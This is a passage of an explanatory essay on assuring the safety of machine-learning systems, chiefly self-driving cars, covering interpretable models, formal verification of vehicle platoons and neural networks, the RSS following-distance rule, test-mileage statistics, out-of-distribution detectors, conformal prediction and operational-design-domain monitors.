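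Explanations work better when they make an answer quicker to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's advice (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). When a maze was easy, explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. When it was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check, people accepted wrong answers less often. People can trace a route marked through a maze and find the wall that blocks it, but a heat map on an X-ray gives a doctor no comparable way to check a diagnosis.

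People can also miss errors in explanations. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts tended to believe a system even when its explanations were wrong. They suggest that driving is different because most people can see whether a pedestrian is crossing. Written explanations may therefore help people catch more misreadings on the road than in a hospital, provided someone is watching.

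### Should important decisions use only readable models?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. An explanation of an unreadable model has to be simpler than the model, so it must be wrong in some cases. If it were right in every case, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

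Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When data come as a table of meaningful facts, such as age or blood pressure, many models usually do about equally well, and there is a good chance that one is readable. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. The additive pneumonia model also lost little or no accuracy by being readable.

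Critics reply that many important tasks do not use tabular data. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so even a short rule about pixels would be useless to a reader. Rudin's group has built image networks that classify a bird, for instance, by matching parts of its picture to parts of training pictures. The matches serve as the explanation. But parts that the network treats as similar may not look similar to a person. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that compressing an image, in a way that people barely notice, could change which parts such a network matched. For text, no readable model is nearly as capable as large language models.

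A middle course is to let unreadable networks recognise objects and use readable rules to decide what to do about them. Uber's software in Tempe partly worked like this, and its explicit labels and goals let investigators trace its wrong predictions. That would have been much harder with a single network that turned camera images directly into a path. But nobody had used the readable parts to find the fault before the crash.

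Readable models also do not guarantee that people will catch mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. Some of them could see exactly how the model calculated each price. Those who saw a simple, readable model were better at predicting its estimates. But when an unusual flat led the model to a badly wrong price, people who could see its workings were worse at correcting it than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra detail distracted them from what was odd about the flat.

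## What can be proved or measured about a system before it is deployed?

People who could see exactly how a model priced New York flats still overlooked its mistakes. Proofs and statistics do not depend on someone noticing an error. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has considered individually. Statistics need fewer assumptions about how a system works, but they cover only the kinds of situation included in testing. Both can miss contextual failures, which tend to break a proof's assumptions and are often too rare to affect the statistics.

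### Checking every choice in a convoy

In model checking, a computer checks every state that a program can reach to see whether any breaks a rule. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies it to software for a platoon, a convoy in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically, about 5 metres apart.

Suppose a lorry is to join in the middle. It sends a request to the leader, which tells the vehicle behind the chosen spot to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres. When the gap is ready, the leader agrees to the request and the lorry's driver changes lane by hand. The lorry's software then turns on automatic speed control, followed by automatic steering once the vehicle ahead is less than 20 metres away.

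In each vehicle, a program called a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent decides what to do, and separate controllers work the steering and speed. The agent keeps explicit records of what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it is trying to achieve (desires) and what it is doing to achieve it (intentions). For example, it starts a lane change only if it has the goal of joining and believes that the leader has agreed. The researchers could therefore write rules about the agent's reasons as well as its actions. One rule was that if the agent never believes the leader has agreed, it never starts to change lane.

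A checker called AJPF ran the agent's actual code with every possible combination of incoming messages and sensor reports. Checking some rules took about 12 hours. The number of combinations doubles with each extra yes-or-no belief, so 20 beliefs give about a million and 40 give about a trillion. Checking a whole convoy this way was not feasible. Kamali and colleagues instead hand-built a simpler model of a leader and three other vehicles, which left out the agents' reasoning and added clocks. A second checker, Uppaal, verified the model's rules in under three seconds.

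| Part of the system | What the researchers proved | What safety still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle's decision program | It changes lane only after believing that the leader has agreed, and turns on automatic steering only after believing that it is close enough | The beliefs are true, and the simplified surroundings include everything that can happen |
| The convoy of four | The leader agrees only after the gap has opened, and joining takes 50 to 90 seconds | Gaps always open on time, the leader handles one request at a time, and the hand-built model matches the code |
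| The steering and speed controllers | Nothing | They work correctly |

The rules in the first row are about the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. If a sensor wrongly reports that the lorry has changed lane, the agent can turn on its speed control in the wrong lane without breaking any of these rules. Kamali and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's decisions are certain only "as long as the environmental abstractions are correct".

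They also left out the procedures for dealing with delayed messages, because AJPF could not verify any rule once the agent included them. This is a serious gap, since delayed messages are a likely cause of outdated beliefs in an agent. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) fills a different gap by adding road space to the model. A vehicle first claims a space in the next lane, and turns the claim into a reservation only if it decides that moving there is safe.

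### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network has no readable beliefs, but a verifier can still calculate limits on its output. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, and one hidden unit:

*h* = max(0, 2*a* − *b*), output = 3 − *h*.

Suppose that a positive output means "stop sign", that *a* can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and that *b* can be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The verifier carries these ranges through the network one step at a time:

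- 2*a* lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
- 2*a* − *b* lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- *h* has the same range, because these values are all above zero.
- The output lies between 3 − 1.1 = 1.9 and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

The output is therefore positive for every input in the range. Testing inputs one by one could never establish this, because the range contains infinitely many.

The method can also give limits that are too wide. If a network subtracted one of two identical copies of *h* from the other, the output would always be zero. A verifier that used only the range of each copy, 0.5 to 1.1, would calculate an output range of −0.6 to 0.6. Cutting both input ranges in half and treating the four combinations separately narrows this to −0.3 to 0.3, but every further cut adds computation. Better verifiers also track how each unit depends on the inputs, so they can cancel the two copies.

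The best current tools combine these two techniques. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 of them did. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a range of inputs, a required output and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 per cent). It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found an input that broke it in 1,182. These examples from the competition give an idea of the range:

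| Network | Learned numbers | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's motion stays stable |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range does not change the label |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the sign |
| Indoor object recognisers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Moving the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre does not change the label |
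| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing chosen pixels, from one to all 150,528, does not change the label |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the problems for the largest network involved changing only a single pixel, whereas the transformers had to be tiny because their calculations are harder to bound. Large language models are also transformers, but they have billions of learned numbers. The 94 per cent figure also depends on which problems contributors submitted, and several had removed the easy ones.

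Guarantees are harder to get for larger changes. One competition network, trained to make verification easier, labelled 84 per cent of small photographs correctly. A verifier could prove that only 66 per cent of all the photographs would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57 per cent correctly, and a verifier could prove that 35 per cent would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to that size.

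Most of these properties concern tiny changes to a known picture. They help against camera noise and some adversarial attacks, but have little to do with context. A network might label a stop sign correctly under every such change and still not account for the sign lying on the back of a lorry. To prove that a network handles towed vehicles, someone would have to describe every picture of a towed vehicle as ranges of pixel values, and nobody knows how to do that.

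Some researchers put an image generator in front of the network they want to verify. In one competition benchmark, the network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator draws those images from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent other variations in the scene. The verifier can then work with ranges of positions and headings, which an engineer can interpret. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it may not cover a taxiway with a fuel truck on it.

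### A following distance with a proof

Engineers can prove that a simple rule is safe and make a driving system obey it, instead of verifying the whole system. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules are meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though no rule can stop other drivers from hitting a car that is boxed in on a motorway.

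The simplest rule sets the minimum distance behind another car:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*𝒻² / 2*b*𝒻

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*𝒻 are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates by at most *a* while it responds and then brakes by at least *b*ᵣ, and that the front car brakes by at most *b*𝒻. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

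Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², rear braking of 4 m/s² and front braking of 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 21² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres.

The rear car travels 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 55.1 metres while braking. The formula subtracts the 25 metres the front car needs to stop.

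The proof is by induction. While the distance is safe, the rear car may drive freely. Once the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula leaves enough room for this even if the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for. Each safe period therefore leads to another without a collision in between. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with a computer theorem prover and turned the model into code for testing in simulation.

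The safe distance of 40.4 metres assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it braked at 10 m/s², the safe distance would be 45.4 metres. If it hit a stationary lorry and stopped almost instantly, the safe distance would be 65.4 metres, so a car that had correctly kept 40.4 metres away could still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that planning for such abrupt stops means treating every car ahead as if it were stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to choose the figures, and accept that these may differ on wet or icy roads, though the car would then need to detect those conditions.

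A rule like this might have helped in Phoenix. It is based on another vehicle's position and speed and a reasonable worst case, so it can be applied without knowing why a pickup is moving the way it is. But the cars would have had to treat the pickup as a vehicle ahead in their lane, and their software might have predicted that the pickup was about to leave the lane.

### How many miles are enough?

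Companies can also measure safety by driving. If an event has probability *p* in each mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* miles with no events, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the event rate is about 3/*n* per mile.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated how much test driving it would take to compare self-driving cars with human drivers. The death rate for human driving in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years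 for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. People often misread it as a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit. To get a probability for the rate itself, engineers need to state how confident they were before the test, which they may be able to justify with earlier tests or a proof about part of the system. The 2019 paper's method uses the most pessimistic starting assumptions that fit this evidence. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical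 Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this reduced the 275 million miles to 69 million, though the reduction is only as reliable as the earlier evidence.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that the count of miles has to start again after any change to the planning software. This is too strict if engineers can show that a change affects only one function, but Waymo's school bus problem began with a software update. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to RAND's figure, but they include crashes, so the formula for zero events does not apply to the record as a whole.

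Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence about rare situations. If a situation arises once in 100,000 miles, the cars would meet it only about 2,700 times in the 271 million miles. If they handled it correctly every time, the upper limit on their failure rate there would be 3/2,700, or about one in 900. Showing that they fail less than once in 10,000 encounters would take 30,000 encounters without a failure, or three billion miles. If a situation arises once in ten million miles, the cars would meet it only about 27 times, and even after handling it correctly each time, they might still fail in about one encounter out of nine.

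### Staging the rare cases

Instead of driving three billion miles, engineers can stage the situation 30,000 times, mostly in simulation. They can then estimate the overall risk by weighting each situation's failure rate by how often that situation occurs. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues that this kind of testing needs a firmer statistical basis, because passing a long list of scenarios does not by itself establish a failure rate.

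Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that a simulator can be good enough to establish that a self-driving car is safe. Even if engineers confirm that it correctly predicts the crash rate of one version of the software, it may miss crashes caused by the next. The new version might do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulated drivers might not react as people would. They also warn that developers may tune a car to pass a fixed list of test scenarios without making it safer in others.

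Staged tests are still useful despite both problems. A failure in simulation often reveals a real fault in the car, though a pass is weaker evidence. Engineers can also check some simulated results against physical tests. For example, Thatcham Research's track tests with a moving dummy supported Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash. However, staged tests cannot include situations that nobody has thought of, which can arise when a car drives in real traffic.

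### Proving the wrong thing

The main objection to proofs is that they cover only what the specification contains. Verifying a system against a wrong specification only makes its harmful behaviour more dependable. For example, engineers could have proved that Uber's software in Tempe always delayed braking for one second in an emergency, and the car would still have hit the woman.

A proof holds only if its assumptions do, and tests have a similar weakness because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. A test that counts only collisions will miss a car that drives past a stopped school bus. Proofs have the advantage that engineers have to write down their assumptions. Anyone can then ask whether 8 m/s² is a reasonable limit for how hard the car in front can brake, and measure how often real drivers exceed it. A network trained on examples may depend on a similar assumption that nobody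 has stated.

McCarthy's qualification problem still applies, though, because engineers who had never considered towing would not have listed "no vehicle is being towed" among their assumptions.

### Does verification have ultimate limits?

*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) argues that we can never be completely certain a proof is correct, even when the specification is right. Whoever checks a proof may make a mistake, so someone has to check the checker, and so on. The chain usually ends with a human, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking can raise the probability that the proof is correct, but never to 100 per cent.

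This is true of all mathematics, so it gives no special reason to distrust proofs about AI. If two independent checkers each miss a faulty proof one time in 100, both will miss it one time in 10,000. Yampolskiy himself accepts that such methods can provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The important question for an engineer who needs a failure rate of one in a billion is how much that assurance would cost.

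In practice, though, verifiers make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Checking that a tool has really proved something is much harder, so the organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

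AI is making this approach more practical. AI systems now write long proofs that a proof checker such as Lean confirms line by line. The checker's core is small enough for experts to examine, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. AI can also write the verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to build Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner. If proofs take less work, engineers could verify much more than they do now. But they still have to choose what to prove, and a language model that helps them list the assumptions may miss some, as models did in the car wash example.

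Yampolskiy also suggests that the more capable a system is, the less anyone can predict, control or verify it. However, it is sometimes possible to verify a property of a system without predicting its behaviour. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but a programmer can prove that it will be legal. Kamali and colleagues proved that a lorry's agent would not start a lane change unless it believed the leader had agreed, and they did not need to predict when the lorry would change lane. Verification is harder when nobody can state the limit precisely, and "do not harm anyone" is harder to specify than "move only to a legal square".

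Another argument for limits comes from a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can build a general test of whether an AI is aligned, meaning that it behaves as people intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that there is no general test, but point out that engineers don't have to accept arbitrary programs. They can build a system from parts already proved safe, and require that it always finishes its calculation.

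Melo and colleagues' reply is convincing for systems that people design with verification in mind. The convoy software was one such system, and the tiny network above was simple enough to verify with a few lines of arithmetic. The reply helps less with large trained networks, which nobody assembled from verified parts. Verifying them usually takes too much computing time, well before Rice's theorem becomes relevant.

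### Putting the evidence together

Each kind of evidence has different gaps, so engineers combine several kinds in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To argue that a car will not run into the vehicle ahead, a company might use a proof of the following-distance rule and support the proof's assumptions with measurements of how accurately the sensors estimate distance and track tests of the brakes on wet roads.

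Regulators have adopted this approach. On 24 June 2026 the UN adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They require a safety case and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Simulators must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026), which partly addresses the concern that they may be unrealistic. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative explained that the draft rules relied more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits systems that meet situations no test designer foresaw, but the regulator must judge whether an argument is sound, which is harder than checking a test result.

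Combining evidence can also create false confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one death per billion hours of driving. To avoid billions of hours of testing, they propose using independent sensing systems, so that a dangerous error requires two of them to fail together. By the 3/*n* rule, 100,000 hours without a failure would limit each system's failure rate to about 3 in 100,000 per hour. The chance that both fail in the same hour is the square of this, or about one in a billion, but only if their failures are independent.

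But if just 1 per cent of each system's failures have a cause that also affects the other, both would fail together about 3 times in ten million hours, 300 times the target. Missing context is one such shared cause. A camera and a radar can both measure the position of a towed pickup perfectly, but the second set of measurements will not correct a prediction that ignores the tow hook.

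## Can a system detect that it is outside the conditions it was built for?

Even if a car's software has no information about tow hooks, a runtime monitor might detect that the scene is unusual and make the car more cautious. The monitor only needs to recognise when the main system is less reliable than usual, not make the right prediction itself. Even so, monitors miss many unfamiliar situations and raise alarms about many ordinary ones.

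### What a monitor can watch

The simplest monitors check the input before the model uses it and may reject, for instance, a picture that is much too dark. Others check how confident the model is, or compare several separately trained models, since these may disagree about an unfamiliar input. A monitor can also compare a model's successive outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that look for labels that flip and objects that suddenly disappear. Uber's software in Tempe changed its label for the pedestrian repeatedly in the five seconds before impact, so such a monitor could have raised an alarm without identifying her.

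All these checks depend on the model's inputs, so, like explanations, they can't distinguish two situations that produce the same inputs. A monitor for the route planner would need an outside fact, such as a weather report, to tell a flood day from a dry day. Other monitors might need a notice of a power cut or a record of a change to the database that supplies the model.

### Two detectors, step by step

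Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise inputs that come from a different source than the training data, such as pictures of objects that the model never learned to name. The oldest common method uses the model's output. A classifier gives each class a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(class) = e^(score of that class) / sum of e^(score) over all classes.

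Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a picture scores of 5 for "stop", 2 for "give way" and 1 for "speed limit", which convert to probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. For an unfamiliar picture the scores might be 2, 1.5 and 1, so the highest probability is only 0.51. The detector flags any picture whose highest probability is below a threshold. Engineers often choose the threshold that lets 95 per cent of familiar pictures through. If the threshold is 0.70, the detector accepts the first picture and flags the second.

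The other method measures distance from the training data:

1. Engineers run the training pictures through the network and save each picture's features, usually the numbers in the layer just before the output.
2. They calculate the average features of each class, and how much the features vary around those averages.
3. For a new picture, the detector measures the distance from its features to each class average.
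4. It flags the picture if even the nearest average is too far away.

The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a difference more heavily in a feature that seldom varies. For two unrelated features it is

*d* = (*x*₁ − *μ*₁)² / *σ*₁² + (*x*₂ − *μ*₂)² / *σ*₂²,

where *μ* is a feature's average and *σ* its standard deviation. Suppose a class has averages of 10 and 4, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture with features 13 and 4 has a distance of 9/4 = 2.25. One with features 10 and 6 has a distance of 4/0.25 = 16, although it differs from the average by only 2 instead of 3.

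*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 23 detectors, including the paper's own PRISM, which uses features from several layers. The scores below are AUCs, here the probability that a detector ranks a familiar picture as more familiar than an unfamiliar one.

| Detector | Everyday photographs | Medical images | Industrial images | Average |
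|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output probability | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Distance, improved version | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| PRISM | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

On videos from inside the body, the output method scored 0.40, worse than guessing, because the network tended to be more confident about unfamiliar pictures than familiar ones. PRISM scored 0.93 on the same videos. But averaged over all three kinds of image, PRISM still accepted about 24 per cent of unfamiliar pictures at the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones.

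Results also depend heavily on how much the unfamiliar pictures differ from the familiar ones. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had mislabelled and that show nothing from its 1,000 classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, whose ImageNet label was "electric ray". At the same 95 per cent setting, the best detector for one strong network accepted 17 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures in an earlier benchmark and 65 per cent of these photographs. Every combination of network and detector accepted at least 51 per cent of them.

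Some of the networks could compare a picture with a list of names for things outside the 1,000 classes. With a list written by a language model, the best of them accepted about 51 per cent of the pictures. With the names of the objects actually shown, it accepted only 6 per cent. The network could distinguish the objects only if someone had listed them in advance, which is McCarthy's difficulty with exceptions.

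Outside image recognition, detectors can fail almost completely. *MOOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that had not trained on unfamiliar examples had a median AUC within 0.01 of 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

### Why a model can be confidently wrong

A network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs must divide its probability between "cat" and "dog", even for a picture of an aeroplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that the aeroplane may happen to have a feature that separates cats from dogs, in which case the network will be confident. Its confidence measures only how clearly the picture favours one known answer over the others, so high confidence doesn't show that any of them could be right.

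There is also a mathematical reason why many networks are overconfident far from their training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that in networks built from units of the form max(0, *x*), the class scores eventually change linearly as an input moves in almost any direction. The gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing, and confidence grows with it. For example, if two classes score 2*t* and *t* at distance *t*, confidence in the first is 0.73 at *t* = 1 and 0.993 at *t* = 5. The proof doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixel values can't grow without limit.

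Detectors that measure an input's distance from the training data can miss unfamiliar inputs when the network hasn't learned the features that set them apart. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which didn't require features that separate dogs from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a distance detector distinguished them from the familiar pictures with an AUC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance.

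Comparing several models also has limits, because with more training data their outputs increasingly agree, even about things that none of them has seen. Adding an "other" class helps only if its examples resemble what the system encounters later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It could classify bottles and cans as "other", but had trouble classifying hamsters and mice that way, because they are more like porcupines.

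They conclude that using such classifiers to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. That seems too strong for practical purposes, given how well PRISM did on factory images. But their examples show that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a situation is familiar. An alarm doesn't prove an error either, since a good model may work well on pictures from a new hospital.

### Conformal prediction

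Conformal prediction makes a model give a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Engineers start with calibration cases, which the model did not train on and whose right answers they know. They score each case by how badly the model did, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave the right answer. For *n* cases and a target error rate *α*, they take as their cut-off the *k*th smallest score, where

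*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.

With 99 cases and a 10 per cent error target, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set for each new input includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For example, if the model gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "vehicle" 0.10, the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". A car's planner can allow for both, and an unusually large set can serve as an alarm.

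If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the first 90, so the set contains the right answer 90 per cent of the time. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the general rate, if no scores tie, as between 1 − *α* and 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1), which is between 90 and 91 per cent here. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though its sets will be larger.

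The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. *Robust Validation* (2020) warns that it can fail even if only the mix of inputs changes, and that it promises nothing about any particular input. Suppose the route planner's sets contain the right answer on 91.6 per cent of dry days and 10 per cent of flood days. With floods on 2 per cent of days, that averages 90 per cent, as promised. In a wet season with floods on 40 per cent of days, it falls to

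0.60 × 0.916 + 0.40 × 0.10 ≈ 0.59.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives an example in which prediction intervals were meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, but did so far less often for a long period. A modified method stayed close to the target, so engineers can allow for some kinds of change. But the ordinary guarantee is weakest when conditions are new, which is when a monitor is most useful.

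### Using information about the surrounding system

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* argues that research on monitoring usually relies on only three kinds of information: the model's inputs, its predictions and, when available, the right answers. The review examines 94 studies that used something more, and classifies each piece of context in three ways:

- The system it describes. This may be the natural system (the part of the world that produces the data) or the technical system (the software that prepares the data, runs the model and uses its predictions).
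- The aspect it covers. This may be a current state, a structure such as a causal link, or a property that people expect or require.
- Its representation. This may be formal, such as a number or a rule, or informal, such as a diagram or a note.

The review found 20 recurring combinations. Ten of the studies used measurements of outside conditions such as weather or time of day. A rainfall reading, for example, describes the state of the natural system as a number.

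The review illustrates the benefit with an invented online shop, whose model predicts which customers are about to leave so that the shop can offer them discounts. One week the number of offers rises by 22 per cent. The model's inputs show that customers have become less active, but a holiday, a rival's sale or a fault could explain this. The engineers find no holiday in the calendar, and the drop affects all groups of customers equally, which makes a rival's campaign aimed at young adults unlikely. They then trace the activity figures to a table of website visits, and learn from another team's message that new software records the length of each visit in a different field. The old field is therefore empty for about 35 per cent of events, and the shop's program has been discarding those visits.

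Because of the message, the engineers know that they need to repair the faulty data rather than retrain the model on it, as they might otherwise have done. The example is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how much time such information saves or how much harm it prevents, and the review doesn't measure either.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Engineers can also check conditions directly against a system's stated limits. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) breaks this into three steps for a driverless truck. The truck must classify the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its operational design domain (ODD), and start a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition. If it fails to detect heavy snow, the other two steps never begin, so the paper suggests tracking how often trucks in service miss snowfall.

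*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a truck that leaves the conditions it was built for without detecting it may no longer be able to stop safely, so the outcome depends on chance if a part then fails. The truck may still seem to drive normally. The paper also notes that a vehicle near the boundary of those conditions may cross it many times in quick succession. A common engineering remedy is to use two limits, for example suspending driving when visibility falls below 100 metres and resuming only when it exceeds 150.

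Operational design domain (ODD) monitors are easy to inspect because they consist of readable rules, but they cover only conditions that someone has listed and that sensors can measure. For example, a monitor that checks weather, speed and type of road would not flag a pickup truck badly hooked to a tow truck on a dry city street.

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first, the ODD monitor, checked the aircraft's position and angle using data from other instruments. The second looked for pictures with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The table gives percentages of all 2,212 test pictures.

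| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD limits | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unusual pictures | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Unusual values inside the network | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The three monitors together caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8 per cent of the pictures to do so. Rejecting that many at random would have caught errors in 8.2 per cent of all the pictures, only slightly less than the 9.7 per cent the monitors caught. The monitor inside the network did about twice as well as chance, and the other two did barely better than chance.

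The monitors were deliberately simple, and the researchers counted a result as wrong unless it located the runway very precisely, so better systems may perform much better. The second monitor was also more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. Under the heaviest noise, 82 per cent of the results were wrong, and the monitor caught them all by rejecting every picture. Rejecting everything is a reasonable response to a failing camera, provided the aircraft has another way to land.

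### What to do after an alarm

A car can respond to an alarm by stopping, slowing down, handing control to a person on board or asking someone remote for help. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a car stops affects how safe the stop is, and that monitors can restrict a vehicle's operation before it reaches its limits.

Each response can fail. A Cruise car further injured a woman by pulling over, Uber's operator was not watching the road, and a remote helper wrongly told a Waymo car that it was not facing an active school bus. Slowing down is often a good first step because it leaves more time for the other responses. A car 60 metres from something strange reaches it in 4 seconds at 15 metres per second, but in 12 seconds at 5 metres per second.

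The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real, and that likelihood is often much lower than a detector's test scores suggest. A detector with PRISM's average results would flag 76 per cent of the minutes of driving that contain an unfamiliar danger, and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. If one minute in 10,000 contained such a danger, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 20 minutes, and only about one alarm in 660 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more dangers.

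Whether a 1-in-660 chance, or 0.15 per cent, justifies a response depends on the cost. Suppose that carrying on into a danger costs 1,000 units of harm. Slowing down costs 1 unit in delay and reduces the harm to 200, while stopping costs 20 units, including the risk of being hit from behind, and prevents the harm entirely. If the danger is real with probability *p*, the expected costs are

carry on: 1,000*p*; slow down: 1 + 200*p*; stop: 20.

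Slowing down is better than carrying on when *p* is above 0.125 per cent, so this alarm narrowly justifies slowing down. Stopping is the best choice only when *p* is above 9.5 per cent. Stopping at every alarm would therefore do more harm than good, as would ignoring every alarm.

### When many vehicles raise the same alarm

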